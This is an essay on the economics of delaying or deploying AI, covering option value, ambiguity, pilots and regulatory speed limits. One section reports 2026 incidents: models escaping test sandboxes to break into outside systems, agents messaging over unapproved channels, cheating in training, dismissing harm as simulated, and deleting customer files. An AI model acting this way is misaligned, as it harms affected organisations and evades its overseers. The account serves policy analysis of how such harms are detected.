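Greater risk makes an option more valuable. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) found that greater ambiguity makes it less valuable, although both give an investor more reason to wait. The paper's example, a patent whose owner must build a factory to use it, has the same structure as Pindyck's widget factory, so Pindyck's numbers can illustrate the result.

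| Next year's price | Build today | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 or $50, with equal chances | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| $170 or $30, with equal chances | $300 | $486 | $186 |
| $150 or $50, with a 0.4 to 0.6 chance of $150 | $200 | $309 | $109 |

The second row has more risk than the first. The average price is the same, so building today is still worth $300, but a firm that waits gains from the higher price and avoids the lower one. The third row has more ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse firm treats the chance of the high price as 0.4. This lowers the value of both building today and waiting, but waiting loses less because a firm that waits won't build if the price falls.

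Nishimura and Ozaki get the same result when profits fluctuate forever and the firm is unsure of their average growth rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 0.2 and no growth on average, a firm should invest once yearly profits reach 8 percent of the project's cost. If it fears that profits could instead shrink by an average of 4 percent a year, it should wait until they reach about 11 percent.

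### Does acting end the ambiguity?

Miao and Wang show that ambiguity can also make people act sooner. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today and whose value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods. If the value first rises to 150, the investor can take a profit of 5 now or wait for a second rise, to 225, which would bring a profit of 80. The investor is very impatient and values money one period away at a fifth of its amount. If the chance of a second rise is one half, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance could be either one half or one quarter, waiting is worth 4 in the worst case, so the investor takes the 5.

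An investor who takes this project gets something worth exactly 150, so acting ends the ambiguity. If the project instead brought in profits for years, and the investor were unsure of their probabilities, ambiguity would lower the value of both acting and waiting. Miao and Wang find that it can lower the value of acting more, in which case the investor waits. The same happens with Nishimura and Ozaki's patent.

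An open-weight release is more like the second case. After the weights are published, the government still doesn't know whether the model is harmful, and the public is exposed to any harm it causes. The founders of an AI company, however, may be in the other case. If they can sell the company for a fixed sum in cash, they get the money whatever its models later do. Ambiguity about next year's offers is then a reason for them to sell now, though the sale doesn't make the public any safer.

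A permanent refusal can also end the government's exposure to ambiguity. Miao and Wang find that a firm that can leave its industry for a known sum does so earlier if its prospects there become more ambiguous. In the release example, refusing is worth 0 whatever the model is like. If the tests cost 5, a government whose worst case is a 0.4 chance of harm would pay for them, because waiting is worth at least 5.4. If its worst case is 0.5, waiting could be worth only 4.5, so it would refuse the model at once and never find out whether it was benign. Ambiguity favours refusal less if the consequences of refusing are ambiguous too, as they probably are when other developers may release similar models.

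### Evidence that misleads

The proof that quasi-option value can't be negative depends on the government interpreting the evidence correctly. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.3 and the government believes its test catches half of all harmful models. But the testers are looking for the wrong kind of damage, so every harmful model passes. After a clean result, the government lowers its estimate to 0.18 and releases the model. The true chance is still 0.3, so the release is worth −1.8. Without the test, the government would have refused the model and lost nothing.

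New technical information can move scientific opinion away from the answer that later proves right, which climate researchers call negative learning. This happened while governments were waiting for better evidence on the ozone layer. By the early 1980s, scientists expected emissions at the 1980 level to eventually destroy only 2 to 4 percent of the ozone, less than they had feared earlier. Many governments took this as support for waiting. But the scientists' models mostly left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles, and scientists then discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica.

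Forecasts of nuclear power went wrong on a larger scale. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission underestimated the cost of future plants by a factor of five. Even its most conservative forecast of American nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eight times too high.

More data may not help if the underlying model is wrong. In simulations of global warming, analysts who did not know about one source of extra warming attributed that warming to carbon dioxide. They became more confident in an overestimate of carbon dioxide's effect, and still predicted too little warming overall.

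A government can allow for this by trusting its tests less. If it thinks the test in the example has a 60 percent chance of being useless, it should treat it as a test that catches only one harmful model in five. A clean result would then lower the chance of harm from 0.3 to about 0.26, and the government would still refuse the model. It could also commission tests that rest on different assumptions, so that a single mistake is less likely to invalidate them all.

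### Have the experts converged?

Experts may also keep disagreeing as time passes. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, estimated threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

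Events since then have not settled who was right. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6 percent. But across these 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

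A newer panel shows some convergence on a different question, how much AI will affect society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that the same people gave nine months apart on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. However, these ratings measure how important people expect AI to be, not how dangerous.

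The institute still finds that forecasts of catastrophe "vary wildly". Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts two estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25 percent, while the expert panel puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent. The panel's figure is lower even though the event it covers, the death of a tenth of humanity, is less extreme than extinction. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent.

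Part of the disagreement might shrink as people see how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. But people may agree on the pace and still disagree about its consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces arguments about existential risk to their roots and finds that 40 percent of those roots concern how causes lead to effects, while only 19 percent concern facts.

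A government's advisers can agree on a decision without agreeing on the probability of harm. If two advisers agree on what a test result means, Bayes's rule multiplies their odds of harm by the same number. The adviser who starts at 0.4 therefore has almost 13 times the odds of the one who starts at 0.05, both before and after a clean result. But if the test catches 80 percent of harmful models, a clean result lowers their probabilities to 0.12 and 0.01. Both are below 0.25, so both advisers would now release the model.

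This fails if they disagree about the test itself. An adviser who thinks a harmful model would hide its abilities from any tester will stay at 0.4. So before agreeing to a delay, a government should ask each side what result would change its mind. The delay may also need to be longer than a year. Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that science is slow because scientists look for evidence strong enough to persuade people who started from different assumptions. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

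### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities covers only the outcomes that somebody has listed. Defenders of waiting can reply that keeping an option open is most useful against outcomes nobody has listed. People can prepare for a danger they have described, such as by building a safeguard, but the freedom to choose again may be the best protection against one they haven't imagined. The bad news principle applies to surprises too, since a government that waits loses only part of an unexpected benefit but may avoid an unexpected harm altogether.

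One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of protection against something unknown, so people could use it to defend any delay, and then another a year later. But one can calculate how likely the surprise would have to be to justify waiting. Take a model with a 2 percent chance of harm, which the government should release today even if a perfect test is on the way. If the model might also have an unforeseen harm of 30 that a year's wait would reveal, waiting is better when the probability of that harm is above about 1.2 percent.

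If the year brings no surprises and the model passes its test, the possibility of an unforeseen harm is the only reason left to wait. Delaying another year would be justified only if the probability of such a harm were above 3.2 percent, although a year without surprises should have lowered the estimate. These figures don't measure how likely an unforeseen harm is, but people who want a second delay would have to make a stronger claim than they made for the first, and explain why another year would reveal what the last one didn't.

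Expert estimates vary so widely that declining to give any number is almost justified. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent and another who considers it effectively zero. But complete ignorance is a poor argument for delay. Miao and Wang show that, for an ambiguity-averse investor, it eliminates the option value of waiting. In the release example, if the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is a model that is certain to be harmful. Even a perfect test is then worth no more than a permanent ban, so the government wouldn't pay anything for it. People who ask for time to learn must therefore believe there is a reasonable chance of good news.

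## Whether waiting teaches anything, or only deployment does

In the release example, the government learns during its year of waiting because testers can study the model while it stays private. If the harm would show only once the public used the model, the government would learn nothing by waiting and should release the model today. Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Some assume learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time and research whether or not anyone uses the technology. Others assume learning by deploying, which economists call learning by doing, in which information arrives only through use.

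### News that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns by waiting. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that from some date on it does damage in every sector that uses it. The planner initially assigns probability μ to a disaster lying ahead. If one does, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 20 years when λ is 0.05. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). With the same λ, it falls from 20 percent to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 5 percent after thirty.

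Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. If none did, the disaster would do no damage and would only provide information. They make this assumption mainly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used.

A sector that is using the new technology when disaster strikes will be unable to switch back with probability η, and will then suffer the damage for good. Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N the rates at which these amounts grow, and ρ the discount rate. The yearly damage is h times Q_N, where h is at least 1. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should use it in a sector when

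Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old output it can no longer return to plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at the rate g.

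Suppose a sector's new technology is 20 percent better (Q_O = 1, Q_N = 1.2) and the damage would be twice the output, with μ = 0.05, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5, ρ = 4 percent and g_O = 2 percent. If the new technology's growth rate, g_N, is 2.6 percent a year, the bracket is 50 + 86 = 136 and the expected loss is 0.17. This is less than the gain of 0.2, so the planner should adopt. If g_N is 3.8 percent, the bracket is 50 + 600 = 650 and the expected loss is 0.81, so she should wait. Only g_N differs between the two cases.

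Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the counterintuitive conclusion that a more promising technology should spread more slowly. First, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes being stuck with the technology much worse. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

A faster-growing technology also becomes better than the old one sooner, which the comparison above leaves out. Acemoglu and Lensman's full illustration includes it. The two technologies start out equally good, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and damages range evenly across sectors from one to five times output. Solving the condition year by year, and assuming that no disaster occurs, gives these dates:

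| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | year 18 | year 9 |
| Share of sectors using it in year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| All sectors use it | year 43 | year 59 |

Adoption of the faster technology should start earlier, but from about year 22 on, fewer sectors should be using it than would be using the slower one. In both cases, adoption begins slowly and then speeds up, because the planner extends it to the most dangerous sectors only when she is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

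The result that faster growth calls for slower adoption reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Using the technology in such a sector yields a net benefit even after a disaster, and faster growth increases that benefit, so the planner should adopt sooner. People who cite the paper to argue that fast progress calls for slow adoption are therefore also assuming that the damage would be large relative to the technology's output.

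Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm's own loss is the square root of the loss to society, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 counts only 2. With growth at 2.6 percent, 92 percent of sectors would be using the technology in year 30 instead of 29 percent. A tax on use could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, higher where firms ignore more of the damage or are more likely to get stuck with the technology.

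### News that comes only with use

Gans (2025) instead assumes that people can learn whether an AI is harmful only by using it. In his model, a planner chooses how widely people use the AI in each of two periods, from x = 0 (nobody) to x = 1 (full use). Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The AI is harmful with probability μ, and if it is, first-period use at level x reveals this with probability x.

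Suppose b = 1, d = 3 and μ = 0.3, and the second period is discounted by a factor of δ = 0.9. A unit of use is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average. A planner who could never learn would choose full use in both periods, for a total of 0.19.

If she can reverse adoption, she should still choose full use at once, but it is now worth much more. Full use is certain to reveal any harm, so she continues in the second period only if the AI is benign, and the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Waiting a period would teach her nothing and be worth only 0.09. Even a pessimist may want to go ahead. At a μ of 0.4, a unit of use loses 0.2 on average, but one period of full use followed by an informed choice is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34. Using the AI to learn about it is worthwhile as long as μ is below about 0.49, whereas the limit would be a third without learning.

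If adoption is irreversible, the planner can expand use later but never reduce it. A first-period level of x is then worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The first part is what she would get without learning. The second is the value of what she learns. Use reveals harm with probability μx, and she can then protect only the share 1 − x that is not yet using the AI. If x is close to 0 she learns almost nothing, and if it is close to 1 she has almost nothing left to protect. The best level is

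x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)),

which is 0.59 here. That is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full use. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula that would give 0.77, but maximising the value that the draft itself sets out gives 0.59.) If better defences reduced the damage from 3 to 2, the planner should go straight to full use.

Learning is thus a reason for an optimistic planner to adopt less if she can't reverse adoption, but a reason for a pessimistic planner to adopt more. If μ is 0.35, the pessimist would refuse the AI if she couldn't learn, but should start at 46 percent adoption if she can. Above a μ of about 0.375, she should refuse it in either case.

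Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, which brings his model close to Acemoglu and Lensman's. A laboratory finds harm, if there is any, with probability q, whatever the level of use. With μ back at 0.3 and adoption irreversible, each unit of use the planner holds back loses her 0.1 in the first period and saves her an average of 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 × q = 0.54q in the second. She should therefore hold back all use if q exceeds about 0.19, and none if q is lower. At q = 0.35, waiting is worth as much as the best partial rollout is when only use can reveal harm.

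| How harm comes to light | Best first-period use if reversible | Best first-period use if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | 100% | 59% |
| In a laboratory that finds 10% of harms | 100% | 100% |
| In a laboratory that finds 50% of harms | 100% | 0% |

The benefit, the damage and the odds are the same in every cell. So two people can agree on all three and still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects to learn by waiting and the other expects to learn only from deployment.

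Gans's case for going faster fits open-weight release poorly. A government can't publish 59 percent of a model's weights, and once it has allowed full release, x is 1 and x(1 − x) is zero. Anything the public learns after that could help only with decisions about later models. The case is much stronger for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw.

### How the harms of 2026 came to light

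The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 are some of the best evidence on how people discover harms. In July, during cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, models that should have had no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. A ban on releasing new models would therefore not have prevented the incident. OpenAI learned how the model behaved by running it internally, without releasing it, and would not have learned this just by waiting.

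Learning from the tests also required someone to examine the results. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others through an unapproved channel and that agents were reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

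The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. In August the company found a fourth incident, evidence of which had been in its files since January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

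All of this happened in tests, which seems to support Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, but the tests revealed the problem by accident. A laboratory's q is low for failures that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had seen milder forms and described them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. But it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

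Once researchers knew what to look for, they learned quickly. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. In one of the real incidents, an internal model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had been increasing during a training run that contributed to the model. This is good evidence that waiting can teach something, since none of it required putting the models into wider use, although the researchers were studying a failure that had already happened.

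Models may recognise that a simulation is fake, and running more simulations won't fix this. In every run in which a model did severe harm, its written reasoning had correctly treated some part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic is cautious about what the percentages imply for real systems. Testers can make tests more realistic by using the real internet, but then any damage is real too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The most informative tests may therefore carry some of the risks of deployment.

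Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. The models in these incidents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The lower rate is the relevant one for a hosted product, but the higher rate is probably the relevant one for an open-weight release, because users can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

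Other problems were discovered outside the developers' tests. In September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already reported, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A government that waits for evidence can't use what a developer knows but doesn't tell it.

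GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and databases after its release, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. If the entry is accurate, testing had identified the type of harm, and deployment showed that it would happen to real customers.

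### When no news is weak evidence

In both economic models, a period without bad news makes the technology look safer, but the 2026 incidents are a reason to discount that evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two further cases, which it rated "critical", until months after they happened. During those months, an outsider would have taken the lack of reports as evidence of safety.

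Suppose any harm is certain to appear within a year of use, but the people in charge hear of it only half the time. A year with no reports then lowers a 20 percent chance of harm to 11 percent. Passing a test that catches half of all harmful models would lower it by the same amount.

The chance of noticing harm matters most to people who want to deploy a doubtful system to learn about it. In Gans's model, with a μ of 0.4 and reversible adoption, full use was worth 0.34 because any harm was sure to be noticed. If the planner learns of harm only with probability s, full use is worth 0.72s − 0.38, which is positive only if s is above about 0.53. Anyone who recommends deployment as a way to learn should therefore be able to say who will monitor for harm and to whom they must report it.

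The number of incidents found in tests is also poor evidence of what share of harms tests can find. Developers can search the transcripts of their own tests, but they can't see what people do with published weights. OpenAI also admits, in the statement Engadget quotes, that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use, so the known cases are those that somebody looked for and chose to publish.

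### What a laboratory can and cannot find

Gans suggests that laboratory results carry over when the process under study works the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials. Much of what worries people about powerful models meets this condition fairly well. Whether a model can find weaknesses in software, or explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, depends mainly on the model, so testers can examine it before release, although they may underestimate what a determined user could get it to do.

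Rare failures are harder to find because they take many trials. If a model does something disastrous once in a million sessions, 10,000 test sessions have a 1 percent chance of showing it, and testers would need about three million for a 95 percent chance. A popular product with ten million sessions a day would show it about ten times on the first day. Developers can also get many sessions without customers, because they run models on an enormous scale during training. When Anthropic examined its training records, it found that in about one episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A test of 150 runs would miss something that rare 96 percent of the time. The records were large enough to show it, but the company had not been tracking this kind of reasoning closely before the incidents.

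Developers who favour releasing models gradually can point to what they learn from malicious users, who are difficult to simulate because they try things that testers haven't thought of. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns, scams and biological misuse, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. This is roughly the learning by deploying that Gans has in mind, since the company could both see the misuse and stop it. Doing both depends on hosting the model. The report can't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

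Harms that depend on how society responds are the hardest to study in advance. Economic Policy lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A trial can make a technology look more or less harmful than it turns out to be. Gans suggests that AI in schools might at first make assessment harder and demotivate students, but in the longer term bring new, more personal ways of learning. A social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour later.

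But if such harms take time to appear even once a system has users, early deployment doesn't reveal them quickly. Gans's result for reversible adoption assumes that the planner learns the truth after one period and can still go back. If reliance on AI tools weakens people's skills but this becomes clear only after ten years, a choice that was reversible at the start may not be reversible by then.

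In the example with a μ of 0.3, if the planner can still go back with probability r when the harm appears, immediate full use is best as long as r is at least 0.41. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, in which half the sectors can switch back, meets this threshold, yet they recommend decades of gradual adoption. The two models differ in other ways too, but much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about learning. If using the technology reveals nothing that waiting would not, the planner has no reason to risk getting stuck early.

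People may learn little about slow social harms from a general delay, and if everyone adopts the technology quickly, they may learn about the harms too late. Universal adoption would also leave researchers without a comparison group. They would learn more if some schools or firms used the technology for years while similar ones did not. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) similarly recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

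## Pilots, staged approval and speed limits

A government can let some people use a model on the developer's servers and watch what happens before deciding whether to allow the release of the weights. It may learn something from this limited access that helps it make the later decision, which it could not reverse once the weights were released.

### What a pilot is worth

In the release example, let a tenth of users have hosted access for a year. Full use in that year would bring 1 if the model is benign and −3 if it is harmful, which is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the pilot earns 0.02. Assume that the pilot exposes a harmful model half the time and never raises a false alarm, and that the government publishes the weights if it finds nothing. The pilot is then worth

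0.02 + 0.9 × (2 + 3) = 4.52,

where 2 is the NPV of release and 3 is the harm the pilot prevents on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 30). Publishing the weights today is worth 2.

Nearly all of the gain comes from information. A pilot that produced no information would be worth 1.82, less than releasing the model today. A laboratory test that also caught half of all harmful models would be worth 4.5 without anyone using the model, so the pilot is worth running mainly if it catches harmful models that the test misses. If the government did both, and their misses were independent, together they would catch three quarters of harmful models and be worth 5.87.

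A pilot can also lead to the release of a model that the government would otherwise refuse. If the chance of harm is 0.3, release has an NPV of −2, and a year of full use would lose 0.2 on average. The pilot loses only 0.02 in its first year, and a clean result then justifies release, so the plan is worth −0.02 + 0.9 × (−2 + 4.5) = 2.23.

At the original 0.2 chance of harm, there is no good reason to limit the pilot to a tenth of users, provided that the government can withdraw the model. Hosted access for everyone would yield ten times as much in the first year and probably provide more information. A small pilot makes sense when use is likely to do more harm than good in the meantime, or when the government doubts that it could withdraw a popular model.

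The pilot also has to be reversible, but hosting a model exposes it to theft and imitation. A generous assumption is that a theft would leave society no worse off than release today would, at a value of 2. Even then, if running the pilot adds just a 0.8 percent chance of theft, it loses its small advantage over a laboratory test that detects as much.

The pilot group also has to be representative. Banks and software firms that the developer has vetted may report many faults, but none of them is likely to try to build a weapon. If choosing such users cuts the share of harmful models that the pilot catches from a half to a tenth, the pilot's value falls from 4.52 to 2.36. Users of a hosted model also can't remove its safeguards, so even a well-chosen group leaves some of the risks of open release untested.

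Companies that adopt AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying a system now, running a pilot and waiting. The pilot earns nothing directly but builds skills that make a later deployment more valuable. It beats waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari, who is an investor, also finds that faster progress can justify delaying full deployment if a system installed today would miss most of the later improvement.

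### Why taxes get the pilot wrong

Developers have their own reasons to run pilots, but they may not choose the size that is best for society. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask how a regulator can correct this when it and the developer hold different beliefs about the risk. In their model, a single developer can sell an AI to everyone at once or to a small group first. The harm grows with the number of users and falls on the whole population, but the developer suffers no more than one household does. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know exactly how optimistic the developer is.

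A pilot with μ users produces information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which information is certain and α is less than 1. The first few users therefore add the most to that probability. If κ is the whole population and α is 0.3, a pilot with a tenth of the population produces information half the time, the same rate as in the pilot above. In Gans's model, a pilot of that size would reveal harm only a tenth of the time.

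In an invented example, an AI brings a benefit of 1 per unit of use in each of two periods, but has a 60 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does 3 of damage per unit. A unit of use therefore loses 0.8 on average. With α at one half and κ equal to the whole population, a pilot on a share x of users loses 0.8x and has probability √x of revealing whether the AI is benign. A benign AI will be worth 1 in the next period, or 0.9 today, so the information is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × √x = 0.36√x. The best pilot covers about 5 percent of users and has a net value of about 0.04. If learning were proportional to use, the regulator should refuse this AI outright.

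The standard economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. One version makes the developer pay for damage after it happens. This works if the developer and the regulator agree on how likely the damage is. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one that is certain its product is safe will release it under any liability rule. Even a developer that shares the regulator's view may take too much risk if it can't be made to pay more than it earns.

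The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxes can get the final decision right. After the pilot, the regulator can take all the revenue from an AI it considers harmful and none from one it considers beneficial, without needing to know what the developer believes. It is harder to get the size of the pilot right.

In the invented case, an advance charge makes each unit of use in the first period cost the developer the same 0.8 that it costs society. But a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of good news values the information at 0.72√x, twice as much as the regulator does, and wants to run the pilot on 20 percent of users. A surcharge of 0.8 per unit would cut that to 5 percent. If the developer saw a 60 percent chance instead, the same surcharge would cut its pilot to less than 3 percent. The right tax therefore depends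 on what each developer believes, and the regulator can't rely on developers to report their beliefs truthfully, because a developer pays less if it pretends to be pessimistic.

A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. Every developer in the example wants a pilot larger than 5 percent, so under a 5 percent limit they all choose 5 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule built on such limits reaches the best outcome in their model. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it sets the size of the pilot, looks at the results, and either approves the AI for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

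The rule is best only by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the optimistic developer is right, it delays a good product. The proof also assumes that developers are no more pessimistic than the regulator, since a limit can't make a cautious developer run a larger pilot, and that neither side knows more than the other and both learn together. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. They see the American reliance on lawsuits as consistent with those conditions, and European bans and supervised trials as closer to their own rule.

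The rule fits open weights less well, because it assumes that the developer can withdraw the AI after the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period counts for nothing. The regulator should then allow any release whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs, which is again the now-or-never comparison. In the release example, this would mean publishing the weights today, which is worth 2, and forgoing the pilot, which is worth 4.52. It would be better to apply the rule to hosted access and treat publishing the weights as a further stage with its own approval.

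### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that progress is irreversible. A developer controls how far it develops or deploys a technology, and this level can rise or stand still but never fall. People learn both as the level rises, as in Gans's model, and as time passes, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. The two kinds of learning can interact, since new evidence may change how people interpret an earlier observation, and a side effect of wide use may become visible only after enough time.

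The technology is either good or bad, and society's gains or losses are larger at higher levels. The developer gives less weight to losses than society does, or more weight to gains. It knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more.

Suppose a unit of use brings society a benefit of 1 a year if the technology is good and a loss of 2 if it is bad, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is bad. Society's expected benefit is 0.1 a year, but a developer that bears only half of the losses expects 0.4. If the technology is bad, a year of research has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. Society should wait, because holding back a unit of use for that year forgoes an expected benefit of 0.1 and avoids an expected loss of 0.27 the following year. The developer would go ahead, because by waiting it would forgo 0.4 and avoid an expected loss of less than 0.14.

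Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how much use she would allow at each point if she controlled the technology herself, given what she knows, and makes that the cap. She updates it as evidence arrives. The developer can choose any level of use up to the cap without penalty, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. In the example, the cap is zero in the first year. It then rises to full use if the research finds no fault, or stays at zero if the research shows that the technology is bad.

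They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the developer privately knows and however little weight it gives to harms. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology herself, because the developer may know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the developer moves as fast as the cap allows, it follows the path she would have chosen. If it goes slower, it does so because caution is worthwhile even for a developer that gives little weight to harms, so it is worthwhile for society too.

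Suppose the regulator's evidence in this example has improved enough for the cap to allow full use, but the developer's internal tests indicate an 80 percent chance that the technology is bad. The developer would then expect to lose 0.6 per unit of use, so it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 1.4 per unit. If the tests had indicated a 40 percent chance, the developer would expect a gain of 0.2 and go ahead, although society would expect a loss of 0.2. The speed limit does not prevent this second case. It guarantees only what the regulator could have achieved with her own information, which may not be much if she is poorly informed. Rules that require developers to disclose test results would therefore make a speed limit more effective.

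Other rules offer the same guarantee, though all of them need the same cap. For example, a regulator could charge the developer at intermediate levels and refund the money as it approached the cap. But she would later have reason to cancel the refund, because without it a developer with bad private news would stop sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator such a reason to change course, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Under it, whatever has happened so far, no other way of continuing would be at least as good in all cases and better in some.

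This is useful because governments find it hard to bind their successors. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare, so the theorem does not guarantee that a government will keep to a speed limit when a powerful company lobbies against it or an election is near.

Both results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn good over time, which happens less readily at higher levels. Safety research is then a second reason for a limit, alongside learning.

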